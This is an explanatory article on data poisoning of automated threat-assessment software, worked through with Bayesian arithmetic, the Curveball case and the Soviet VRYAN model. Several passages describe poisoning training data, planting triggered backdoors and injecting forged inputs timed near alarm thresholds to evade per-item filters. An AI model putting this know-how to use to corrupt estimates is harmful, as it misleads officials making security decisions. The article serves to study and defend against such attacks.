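# Data poisoning of automated threat assessments through trusted feeds

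## How data feeds become a threat estimate, and where false data can enter

Some intelligence and security services now use software to help judge the likelihood of an attack from evidence of uneven quality. The software reads several feeds, which are continuous streams of data such as sensor readings, news articles, intercepted signals or analysts' reports, and produces a threat estimate. This is a number, a grade or a written judgement of how likely or how serious a threat is. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that such software learns from, looks up or reads. It can let an adversary change the threat estimate without breaking into the software itself.

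In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a military system of this kind might work. Analysts ask it for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving, then returns a ranked list of targets with a confidence level for each. An adversary could try to falsify any of these inputs. The civilians' posts would be very easy to fake, but a well-designed system gives them less weight. The intercepts are harder to fake and probably count for more.

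### One reading, from the roadside to the official's desk

Suppose a defence ministry runs a model that estimates the chance of an armed raid across the country's northern border in the next seven days. The model's feeds are vibration sensors buried beside roads, intercepted radio traffic, regional news and reports from the ministry's own analysts.

Before any data arrives, the analysts choose indicators, which are observable events that may be signs of a threat. The ratification draft of Edition B of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* places this choice before collection, because the indicators shape the plan for what to collect. One of the ministry's indicators is heavy vehicles moving towards the border at night.

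At 02:14 a sensor reports nineteen heavy vehicles in ten minutes, compared with two on an ordinary night. The reading is an anomaly, meaning it departs from what is normal for its feed.

Software then cleans the reading by converting its time to a common clock, removing duplicates, throwing out impossible values and filing it under the right indicator. Nineteen vehicles is high but possible, so the reading passes. *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum by Hershkovitz (2026) for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), points out that normalising data and removing duplicates may also strip away small irregularities that would have revealed tampering. If a forger had spaced the nineteen vehicles exactly thirty seconds apart, the spacing would look odd in the raw signal but would not show in the count.

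The system then applies a source weight, which sets how much each feed counts in the threat estimate. The ministry's sensors have a weight of 0.8 and regional news has 0.3, because the sensors have been right more often. Finally, the model combines the weighted reading with its other information and raises its estimate from 35 to 44 per cent.

An official reads the result as a sentence, with the probability expressed in words. In NATO's table of probability terms, 10 to 40 per cent is "unlikely" and 40 to 60 per cent is an "even chance", so a nine-point rise changes the wording if it crosses 40 per cent, but a rise from 20 to 29 per cent changes nothing the official sees. A second false item, such as a forged news story about a convoy, might raise the stated confidence as well as the probability, because NATO associates high confidence with good information from several kinds of collection.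 The official doesn't see the reading's provenance, meaning the record of where it came from and who has changed it, because that stays in the database.

### What makes a feed a priority feed

The ministry's sensor line is a priority feed, meaning that the system weights it more heavily, reads it first or checks it less than other feeds because it is trusted. A designer can give a feed any one of these privileges without the other two.

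The most visible difference between the sensors and the news is their weight. The sensors are weighted at 0.8 and news at 0.3, so a false sensor reading moves the estimate further than an equally alarming false news story. The difference in speed is easier to overlook. Sensor readings enter the estimate within a minute, while news waits for an analyst who arrives at eight. A feed also often gets fewer checks because it is valuable. The ministry requires a second source before it counts a news report, but it makes an exception for the sensors because nobody else has instruments on that road.

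There is a good reason for each decision, since a raid could be over by eight o'clock. Together, however, the decisions mean that a false reading can have its full effect before anyone has looked at it.

The usual grounds for trusting a source also provide little evidence that its current reading is true. A channel can have a good record even if an adversary controls it, because the adversary can let it carry true, harmless reports for years before using it. For sensors, NATO bases the rating partly on how accurate the system is known to be. But knowing how well an instrument measures vibration does not establish that a message came from that instrument.

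### The Admiralty code, and what one number loses

Human intelligence officers have a tool for keeping trust in a source apart from belief in a report. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War, gives each item a letter for the source and a number for the content. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out both scales, here somewhat shortened:

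| Source reliability | Meaning | Report credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No doubt; a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time | 2 | Not confirmed; consistent with other information |
| C | Doubt; has given valid information before | 3 | Not confirmed; agrees with some other information |
| D | Significant doubt; has given valid information before | 4 | Not confirmed; possible; no other information exists |
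| E | Untrustworthy; a history of invalid information | 5 | Not confirmed; contradicted by other information |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

NATO requires officers to judge a source's reliability and its report's credibility independently, so that neither grade raises the other. This separation is important when someone has corrupted a priority feed. If the sensors report a convoy while satellite images and radio traffic show an empty road, an officer following this rule would grade the report A5, meaning that the source is completely reliable but other evidence contradicts the report. Either something surprising has happened or the source has become unreliable, and both possibilities warrant a call to check.

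Suppose software merges the two grades by scoring each scale from 5 (best) to 1 and taking the average. An A5, an improbable report from a reliable source, then scores 3, the same as a C3, a middling report from a middling source, and an E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source. This formula is invented, but any formula that lets a good grade on one scale make up for a bad grade on the other will hide the A5 in much the same way.

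In practice, officers may not grade reliability and credibility independently. Icard recounts a 1968 analysis by Baker, McKendry and Mace of 695 ratings that US Army intelligence personnel gave during field exercises. About 87 per cent paired matching grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on), B2 alone made up 75 per cent, and the officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. This pattern does not prove careless grading, because good sources do tend to send true reports. It is more telling that the officers' ratings differed from the instructors' answers about 15 per cent of the time for reliability and about 49 per cent for credibility, the grade that depends on checking a report against other evidence.

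Working software has tended to keep the number for credibility and drop the letter for source reliability. *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains how CISA scores the records of suspicious network activity that organisations share through its service. CISA adapts the credibility scale and converts each rating to a single figure, from 10 for improbable through 30, 50 and 70 to 90 for confirmed. The scoring is automatic and takes no account of the submitter's reputation. Recipients can handle records faster by acting on those above a threshold and discarding the rest.

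Ignoring reputation helps here, because a record doesn't score higher for coming from a trusted firm. But the score then depends on matches. If a record marked as malicious is not on the list of known harmless patterns and matches something that CISA's own sensors have observed, it counts as confirmed and scores 90. A record that an analyst has verified, but that has no such match, scores 70. A match may show only that the pattern has appeared somewhere, not that it is hostile.

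The people who drafted STIX, the common format for exchanging such records, argued about this in 2016. Terry MacDonald (2016) wanted separate fields for the source and the information, and doubted that one number from 0 to 100 was good enough. Dave Cridland, quoted in Keirstead (2016), did not think the Admiralty code could map to a single score at all. A participant who signed as John (2016) described how one tool might store "high" confidence as 100 and a second might display that 100 as Admiralty grade 1, which means confirmed by other sources. The conversion alone would then make an unconfirmed report look corroborated. Sarah Kelley later circulated a proposal that kept the single number and made conversion from Admiralty credibility compulsory.

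The F grade loses the most meaning when converted to a number, because it indicates that a source has no reporting history. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces guidance that F does not necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy. A low number would treat a new source as if it had proved unreliable, while a middling number would imply a track record it does not have.

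### Three ways in

False data can reach the ministry's model by three routes. Training poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An adversary might alter the archive of past nights so that convoys before a raid look ordinary. Retrieval poisoning corrupts the documents a model looks up when it answers, such as a reference file on foreign army units used to explain what nineteen vehicles could be. Input injection sends a working model false data as if it were a current observation, such as a forged message from the sensor at 02:14.

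| | What the adversary must reach | How long the effect lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning | An archive, public dataset or set of labels that developers will use | As long as the model stays in service, and longer if its successor learns from the same data | Retraining on clean data, or replacing the model |
| Retrieval poisoning | The document store, or an outside source that supplies it | As long as the model can find the document | Deleting the document and its copies |
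| Input injection | A sensor, its data link, or an account that may submit reports | Until the reading expires or someone corrects it | Discarding the reading and recalculating |

Deleting corrupted training records does not change a model that has already learned from them. Hershkovitz describes the available methods for repairing a trained model, such as making it "unlearn" particular data, as immature and costly. Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model can pass every ordinary test.

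*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, similarly separates the environment where a model trains from the one where it operates. The attacks it reviews on working models often need many trial queries or inside knowledge, because the attacker is crafting an input that the model will misinterpret. Input injection into a threat estimate can be much cruder, because the attacker forges a message with false content that the model interprets correctly.

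False data that enters by one route can also spread to another. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers will keep retraining a model on data from its daily operation. If nobody removes the false 02:14 reading, the archive will show that nineteen vehicles passed that night and no raid followed. The next version of the model may then learn that convoys are harmless and miss a real raid. Hershkovitz likewise argues that once developers train a model on retrieved documents, the falsehoods in them pass into the model itself.

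In stricter usage, "poisoning" means only attacks on training. Kiribuchi and colleagues map their categories onto the 2025 taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists data poisoning separately from evasion (feeding a finished model deceptive input) and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a language model will read). But usage is not settled, and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks has an entry for the "poisoning" of retrieved documents. The wider sense is more useful for threat estimates because a defender looking at a wrong number does not yet know how the false data got in.

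### What the adversary wants

Technical writers usually sort attacks by their effect on the model. Hershkovitz separates availability attacks, which degrade the model's overall performance, from integrity attacks, which change particular outputs and leave the rest unchanged. For a threat estimate, it helps to sort attacks by what the official ends up believing.

An adversary may want to raise a false alarm, so that the ministry moves troops to the wrong place or frightens its neighbour. This generally means adding false evidence, which is convenient to do through a live feed. Hiding a real threat through a live feed is harder, since true reports keep arriving and the adversary has to block or outweigh them. Corrupting the training data avoids that difficulty. In one of Hershkovitz's hypothetical examples, an adversary labels pictures of enemy vehicles as civilian trucks, so the model under-reports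 those vehicles. In another, a backdoor makes the model classify any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly.

The remaining aim is to make users distrust the system, and it is the only one that benefits when the false data is discovered. After three false reports of convoys, the ministry might cut the sensors' weight from 0.8 to 0.2, and a real convoy would then barely raise the threat estimate. A faulty sensor could cause the same result, so the damage alone does not prove there was an adversary.

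### Upstream of the person deceived

Hershkovitz's central argument is that propaganda deceives people who read it, whereas poisoning corrupts the data behind an estimate before anyone reads the estimate. The person deceived may never see the false item, only an estimate that already incorporates it, so even a sceptical official can question only the estimate's conclusion.

The memorandum compares the system to a three-storey building, with data at the bottom, the algorithm above it, and the application at the top, where people read the output and act. The 02:14 reading enters as data, the source weight increases its influence in the algorithm, and the application shows an "even chance" of a raid. Each layer can pass its own check: the reading is in the right format, the model scores well on clean test data, and the official has read the assessment carefully.

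A human reviewer may miss false data, despite common assurances to the contrary. Hershkovitz notes that analysts and models increasingly draw on the same sources, including Wikipedia, so an analyst who checks a claim may find the same falsehood and mistake it for confirmation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people under time pressure tend to over-trust automated outputs and verify them less.

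Some of this problem is older than the memorandum suggests. NATO's doctrine already describes the intelligence community as a primary target for deception, and a minister who read a summary of a double agent's reports also received false information without seeing the original. Software now allows far more items to reach an estimate without anyone reading them.

There is less evidence that adversaries are poisoning data than the memorandum's summary implies. Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in the summary, but attacks through the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical, according to the chapter on training. In two of the four leading cases, researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do. One involved Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, and the other involved dosing models for the drug warfarin.

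## Why many small anomalies can move the estimate

The sensor reading at 02:14 raised the ministry's estimate from 35 to 44 per cent, enough that someone might ring the border post. Twenty fainter signs can move the estimate much further, even if none of them would justify a call on its own. A large change is correct if the signs are separate pieces of evidence, but the estimate should barely move if they are the same piece of evidence repeated twenty times. An adversary can gain a great deal from software that doesn't distinguish between these cases.

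### How evidence multiplies

The standard calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 1 per cent chance of a raid is odds of 1 to 99. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the item is if the threat is real as if it is not. Suppose a fuel depot near the border stays open past midnight in 13 per cent of the weeks before a raid and in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks. A late night at the depot has a likelihood ratio of 13/10, or 1.3.

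The rule for combining odds with evidence follows from Bayes' theorem. Write T for "the threat is real", N for "there is no threat" and E for the evidence, and read P(T | E) as the probability of T given E. The theorem gives

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

and the same equation holds with N in place of T. Dividing the equation for T by the equation for N removes P(E):

P(T | E) / P(N | E) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | N)]

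The posterior odds (after the evidence) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio. By this rule, the 02:14 reading had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.46.

When a second item arrives, the odds multiply again, but the new ratio must allow for the item already received. It is P(E₂ | E₁, T) / P(E₂ | E₁, N). If the items are independent, meaning that the first is no help in predicting the second once it is known whether a raid is coming, then E₁ drops out and each item keeps its own ratio:

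posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose that in a quiet season the ministry puts the chance of a raid at 1 per cent, and twenty independent anomalies then arrive, each with a ratio of 1.3. Multiplied together, the twenty ratios come to about 190. The odds of a raid rise from 1:99 to about 190:99, which brings the estimate to about 66 per cent.

The estimate rises unevenly. The first anomaly moves it from 1 to 1.3 per cent, and after ten it is still only 12 per cent. The eighteenth moves it from 47 to 53 per cent, although it is no stronger as evidence than the first. An official who asked why the estimated chance of a raid had passed 50 per cent might be told about an event as minor as a fuel depot staying open late.

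### One claim that arrives twenty times

Circular reporting occurs when one original claim returns through several channels and people count it as independent confirmation. For example, an exile group claims on its website that the depot was open. A regional newspaper repeats the claim, a radio station reads out the newspaper's story, a friendly intelligence service passes on the broadcast, and one of the ministry's analysts summarises all of it in a report. If every outlet copies whatever it receives, the copies were certain to follow the first claim whether or not there was going to be a raid, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. If there are twenty such items, the first should raise the estimate from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, and the other nineteen should leave it there. If all twenty are counted as independent, a forger has to write only one false story to get the effect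 of twenty.

Most real sources fall somewhere between copies and strangers. To see how much a partial connection matters, suppose that each feed gives a numerical reading with Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors of the same size, and that the errors of any two feeds have a correlation of r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. If one reading has variance σ², the average of n readings has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent readings would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent readings:

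m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If all n readings are equally alarming, their joint likelihood ratio is one reading's ratio raised to the power m. For twenty readings with a ratio of 1.3 and a starting estimate of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of readings | Joint likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 190 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 82 | 45% |
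| 0.05 | 10.3 | 15 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, twenty readings carry as much information as about two independent ones, and twenty thousand would still carry less than two, because m cannot exceed 1/r. The top of the table is more worrying for anyone who builds such a system, because a correlation of 0.05 would be easy to miss in a short run of data, and ignoring it raises the estimate from 13 per cent to 66 per cent.

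Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that when sources' errors have a joint distribution, a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that when the dependence is positive, the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

Sources can also overlap without copying each other. Suppose three analysts have all read the same intercept, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and each has also seen one sign that the others have not, with a ratio of 1.3. Each honestly reports a combined ratio of 5.2. Software that multiplies the three reports gets 141 and an estimate of 59 per cent. Counting the intercept only once gives 8.8 and an estimate of 8 per cent. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how shared information makes experts' opinions dependent in this way.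 The software can combine the reports correctly only if the analysts say what they have read.

When nobody knows how the sources are connected, a more drastic answer is to use a single source and ignore the rest. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) show that this is a best strategy when there are two states and two actions, such as raid or no raid and alert or no alert, and the goal is the highest guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation. It removes double counting, but it would be dangerous for the ministry. The result assumes that the decision-maker understands each source well in isolation. If an adversary controls the chosen source, that assumption is false, and the ministry is ignoring the feeds that might have contradicted that source.

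### Weights, alarms and filters

A forger can also get a large effect from a single feed with enough source weight. Suppose the ministry scores each of ten feeds from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. The sensor line has half the total weight, and the other nine share the rest equally. Raising the sensor line's score by 10 points raises the average by 5. If all ten feeds had equal weight, the same forgery would raise it by 1. To raise the average by 5 without touching the sensor line, the forger would have to raise the other nine scores by an average of 10 points.

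Source weights also matter in a system that multiplies likelihood ratios. The system can apply them by raising each ratio to the power of its source's weight. With the ministry's weights of 0.8 for sensors and 0.3 for regional news, twenty independent anomalies, each with a ratio of 1.3, would raise a 1 per cent estimate to 40 per cent if they came from the sensors, and to less than 5 per cent if they came from the news.

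Averaging limits the damage in that agreement between feeds doesn't raise the estimate. If twenty feeds all score 30, the average is 30, whereas multiplication would push the estimate higher. But a system that averages over reports instead of feeds gives more weight to the sources that report most often, even if nobody has decided to trust them more.

A small shift in the estimate can matter a great deal if it crosses an alarm threshold or the boundary between "unlikely" and an "even chance". Suppose the ministry sends a brigade to the border when the weighted score reaches 50. On a night when the score is 46, one extra point would not be enough to send the brigade, but five would. A forger who can guess the score therefore does best to wait until honest events have brought it close to 50. The brigade commander may receive only the word "alert", and would then be unable to tell whether the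 score was 51 or 90.

Filters that check one item at a time offer little help. Suppose a duty officer reviews any item with a likelihood ratio above 3. The officer would review a single forged item with a ratio of 190, but not five forged items with a ratio of 2.9 each, even though their combined effect is slightly larger. Lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical. A late night at the fuel depot happens in one ordinary week out of ten, so a filter strict enough to catch a forged report of one would also stop the true reports.

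### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies gave great weight to an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had invented a claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his claims to the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies the service as Germany's. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report to the US president, reconstructs what happened next.

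Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, circulated 95 reports from Curveball. The CIA circulated five more in 2000. Three other people supplied one report each on mobile facilities, so Curveball accounted for about 97 per cent of the human reporting on the subject.

Over the same period the agencies became more certain. In the late 1990s they had estimated that Iraq could have biological weapons. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by all the agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" them. It credited the information on mobile facilities to multiple sources, which was literally true. But a CIA official who had called a meeting about Curveball that December later told the Commission that, without Curveball, the assessment had one other human source, "but not much more".

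The three supporting sources were also weak. Defense HUMINT had declared one a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another contradicted his account after the war. The CIA eventually discovered that the third was not the direct source of the information it had credited to him.

Several ordinary practices made it hard to see how few people the reports came from. Analysts could not tell from the text of most CIA reports whether a series came from one source or several. The short articles in the President's Daily Brief seemed to provide new confirmation even when they all drew on one source. Allied services exchanged conclusions without revealing their sources, which the Commission considered one reason Western services had seemed unanimous about Iraq.

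Some of the evidence for Curveball had a likelihood ratio close to 1. His defenders pointed out that buildings stood where he had placed them. A CIA operations officer replied that this showed only that he had been there, since a liar who knew the site would have described the buildings just as well. Evidence against him received less attention. A solid, six-foot wall stood across the path that the mobile units supposedly used. Satellite pictures showed the wall, but analysts set this aside, speculating that it might be a temporary structure intended to deceive them.

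Counting explains only part of the error. Nobody was multiplying likelihood ratios, and the Commission attributed the failure first of all to strong assumptions about Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before. In the odds formula, such assumptions raise the prior, so analysts who already expected to find weapons needed fewer reports to persuade them. Ten independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would move an analyst who starts at 1 per cent to 12 per cent, and one who starts at 50 per cent to 93 per cent.

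The CIA's hypothesis was that Curveball lied to win permanent asylum, and its investigators found no evidence that any organisation had directed him. His case was not an example of an enemy poisoning a feed either. The agencies multiplied his lie by mistake, but an adversary who understood their habits could have achieved the same result on purpose.

The false reports also affected an estimate on a different subject. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's claims about biological weapons moved them back towards their earlier view, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

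### More watching, more anomalies

The agencies' judgement on chemical weapons depended mainly on satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots. From March 2002 analysts thought they were seeing more of this traffic and inferred that Iraq had resumed production. But the United States had more than doubled its imagery collection against suspected Iraqi weapons programmes during 2001 and 2002, and had expanded its coverage of suspect sites that March. One of the most important depots had not been under regular observation before, so analysts didn't know its normal level of traffic. The pictures were genuine, but the Commission concluded that the apparent increase might have come at least partly from taking more of them.

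The odds rule shows how large this error can be. Suppose the ministry watches 200 independent indicators like the fuel depot, each of which appears in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks and 13 per cent of weeks before a raid. An ordinary week will produce about twenty anomalies. Software that multiplies only the ratios for those anomalies will report a 66 per cent chance of a raid, although nothing unusual has happened. The 180 indicators that did not appear are also evidence. Each has a ratio of 87/90, or about 0.97, and together they bring the estimate down to 0.4 per cent. Anyone working from a long catalogue of indicators, as Soviet intelligence did in the early 1980s, needs to count the ones that do not appear.

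Counting the quiet indicators corrects an honest mistake, but it doesn't stop a forger from moving the estimate. If someone adds twenty false anomalies to the twenty that occur in an ordinary week, the full calculation with quiet indicators gives 62 per cent.

### When the estimate is hard to move

Strong contrary evidence can outweigh many weak anomalies. Suppose a satellite image shows that the places where a raiding force would gather are empty, and that such an image is twenty times more likely if no raid is coming than if one is. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05, which lowers the estimate from 66 per cent to about 9. But if analysts assume that the enemy would have hidden the force anyway, they give the image a ratio of 1, much as the analysts in 2002 did with the wall, and the estimate stays at 66 per cent.

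A well-calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often events occur, is also harder to manipulate. If the true ratio for each anomaly is 1.1 and not 1.3, twenty independent ones raise the estimate to 6 per cent instead of 66. But the true ratio is hard to obtain. A rain forecast can be checked every day, while a ministry may have only a handful of past raids to learn from, too few to distinguish 1.1 from 1.3.

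A model can also resist poisoning if it includes explanations other than "raid" and "no raid". Suppose the ministry watches only twenty indicators and all of them appear in one week. If they are independent, the chance of that before a raid is about two in a billion billion, and in an ordinary week it is about 190 times smaller. The formula returns 66 per cent because it compares only these two explanations, even though both make the result extremely unlikely. A model that also allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a fault or forgery that triggers every indicator at once would attribute the result almost entirely to that, and its threat estimate would stay near 1 per cent. A forger could weaken this defence by adding only a few anomalies a week.

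Finally, a model that accounts for how its sources depend on one another will discount repetition, as the table of correlations shows. But designers would normally estimate those correlations from past data, collected when the feeds may have been independent. An adversary who gains access to ten feeds and coordinates their reports creates a dependence that is absent from the past data. The model will still treat the feeds as ten independent sources unless something else limits their combined effect, such as a check for copied material or robust aggregation, which combines data so that a limited number of false values cannot move the result far.

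## The Soviet VRYAN model and the 1983 war scare

In the late 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union created two systems to warn it of an American nuclear attack, both run by the KGB, its security and foreign intelligence service. One was a computer model called VRYAN, which scored Soviet strength against American strength. The other was Operation RYAN, a worldwide watch for signs of a coming first strike. The United States was not planning an attack, but the KGB's leaders spent several years warning their officers that one was possible. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war in November 1983.

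The names of the VRYAN model and the RYAN watch both come from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", with the V adding "surprise". Officials and historians have often used the names interchangeably, which can suggest that the watch shared the model's mathematics. Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a top-secret report of February 1990 by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out. Much of the evidence about the watch comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, and from the files of East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi.

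### The model's score

The KGB developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. According to the Advisory Board, the KGB had told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could not assess the "correlation of forces" without such a model. The Soviets used that term for the overall balance of power, including economics and politics as well as weapons.

Military and economic specialists reportedly built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, and a program kept recalculating the balance as the data changed. The Board did not see the elements, but it understood that the designers had chosen factors they considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee contributed secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the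 results once a month.

The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold; below it, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

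These numbers measured relative strength, and they became a threat estimate only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The Board thought that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Clean data might therefore have produced much the same alarm. The weak point was the inference that the United States might attack because it could, and checking the 40,000 elements would not have revealed that mistake.

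The same assumption would have made the model sensitive to American bluffing. If the score was a simple ratio of Soviet to American strength, overstating American strength by one-eighth would have lowered it from 45 to 40. A government may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack, but VRYAN would have scored the exaggeration as growing danger. There is no evidence that bluffing explains the score of 45, and real economic trouble in the Soviet Union could also have lowered the score.

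It is also unclear what the Soviet leaders would have done if the model had put their country at 39. One sentence in the Board's report describes the Soviet Union launching a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, but censors removed the words introducing this claim, so the released text does not show who made it. The Board found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on the model's results. It could not determine how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, but suspected that it appealed to the top leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the calculation looked scientific.

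### The watch for a first strike

Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, announced Operation RYAN at a closed conference in May 1981. He told KGB officers that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. A KGB institute had until November to prepare the first instructions. The Advisory Board reported that some officers abroad blamed this deadline for the instructions' poor quality. The KGB's annual report for 1982, quoted in Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, confirms that the danger of nuclear attack had become a main concern.

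In February 1983 Moscow sent detailed orders to the KGB station in London. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where people might shelter or evacuate, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the places where leaders would make nuclear decisions. They were also to keep track of the decision-makers themselves, military bases, lines of communication, and the heads of churches and banks. Moscow expected seven to ten days between a preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself, so a change in any of these might give useful early warning.

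Other orders were even broader. The Advisory Board listed instructions to track money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. In 1984 the London residency received orders to watch slaughterhouses and post offices.

The telegram's full text is available only in translation. Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published it in 1991, but reproduced just the first page of the Russian original. Nate Jones, who wrote one of the three parts of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, argues that KGB annual reports and files from other Eastern Bloc countries support Gordievsky's account of the operation.

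By October 1983 the KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators. It later condensed them into a catalogue of 292, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). The Stasi's copy runs to forty pages, and its covering letter dates from August 1984, so officers were not using this list during the crisis of November 1983. The indicators cover politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. They include activity in the White House car park and the treatment of the most important papers at the US National Archives. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, the HV A, also told its officers to look for prominent people and their families suddenly leaving home or moving into secure accommodation.

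Jones and his co-author Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, judge the catalogue differently. Fischer considers the whole approach out of date. Stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle might precede a war that takes months to prepare, but a third of US strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert. He suggests the planners were drawing on their experience of the German invasion in 1941. Jones finds the full catalogue more rational than the shorter list Gordievsky published, and points out that the watchers had discovered the two aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. That discovery is good evidence that the KGB could observe its targets closely, but much weaker evidence that its observations could distinguish a country about to attack from one that was simply well prepared.

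### About three anomalies a day

A watch on 292 indicators would also produce constant false alarms. Nobody has published how often each indicator appeared for harmless reasons, but if each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so on any day, an average of about three would appear daily (292 × 0.01 = 2.92). At least one would appear on about 95 per cent of days (1 − 0.99²⁹² ≈ 0.95), and seven or more would appear on about ten days a year.

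Over two weeks, the watch would produce about 41 anomalies and more than 4,000 normal observations. An officer who passed on only the anomalies could fill every report without inventing anything. As in the odds calculation with the fuel depot, including the normal observations would keep the total from looking alarming.

The KGB partly guarded against selective reporting. The Advisory Board noted that the 1983 orders required residencies to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, the first time they had to send such "negative" reports. But the London residency often missed its deadline, and Moscow had to send reminders. If officers were more likely to skip a report when they had nothing to put in it, the reports Moscow received would have been more alarming overall than what its officers observed.

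Coverage was also incomplete. According to a Stasi report from the mid-1980s, the HV A covered 226 indicators, or 77 per cent of the total, "though to varying degree". The other 66 would have shown nothing whether or not anything was happening, so an analyst who took that as a sign of calm would have been falsely reassured.

The assumption of independence makes the watch look better than it was. A large military exercise involves moving troops, changing communications and handing out protective equipment, and Jones found indicators for all of these in the catalogue. Suppose one exercise sets off ten indicators on the same day. If the indicators were independent, ten or more would appear together only about once in three years, so the result would look extraordinary. But NATO held exercises every year. The KGB had good reason to watch them, since Soviet planners thought NATO might use one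 to conceal an attack, but it needed to compare each exercise with earlier exercises rather than with ordinary days.

### Reports that their authors doubted

Gordievsky described Operation RYAN as a vicious circle. Moscow told its officers abroad to look for preparations for war, and they had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more.

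According to the Advisory Board, none of the London officers who worked on political reporting for the watch believed that an attack was imminent. Two complained to the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the residency was partly responsible, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

In March 1984 the residency learned from a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. Later that month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. Another officer reported a local campaign for blood donors, which matched the instruction to look for blood drives. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

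The newspaper story about an exercise was public in London but reached Moscow as an urgent secret cable with no clear origin, because KGB officers customarily left specific sources out of their reports. An analyst in Moscow could have mistaken the cable for confirmation of what the newspapers were already printing. The same fault made Curveball's reports look like the work of several people, but here Moscow's demand for evidence also helped to produce the reports it received.

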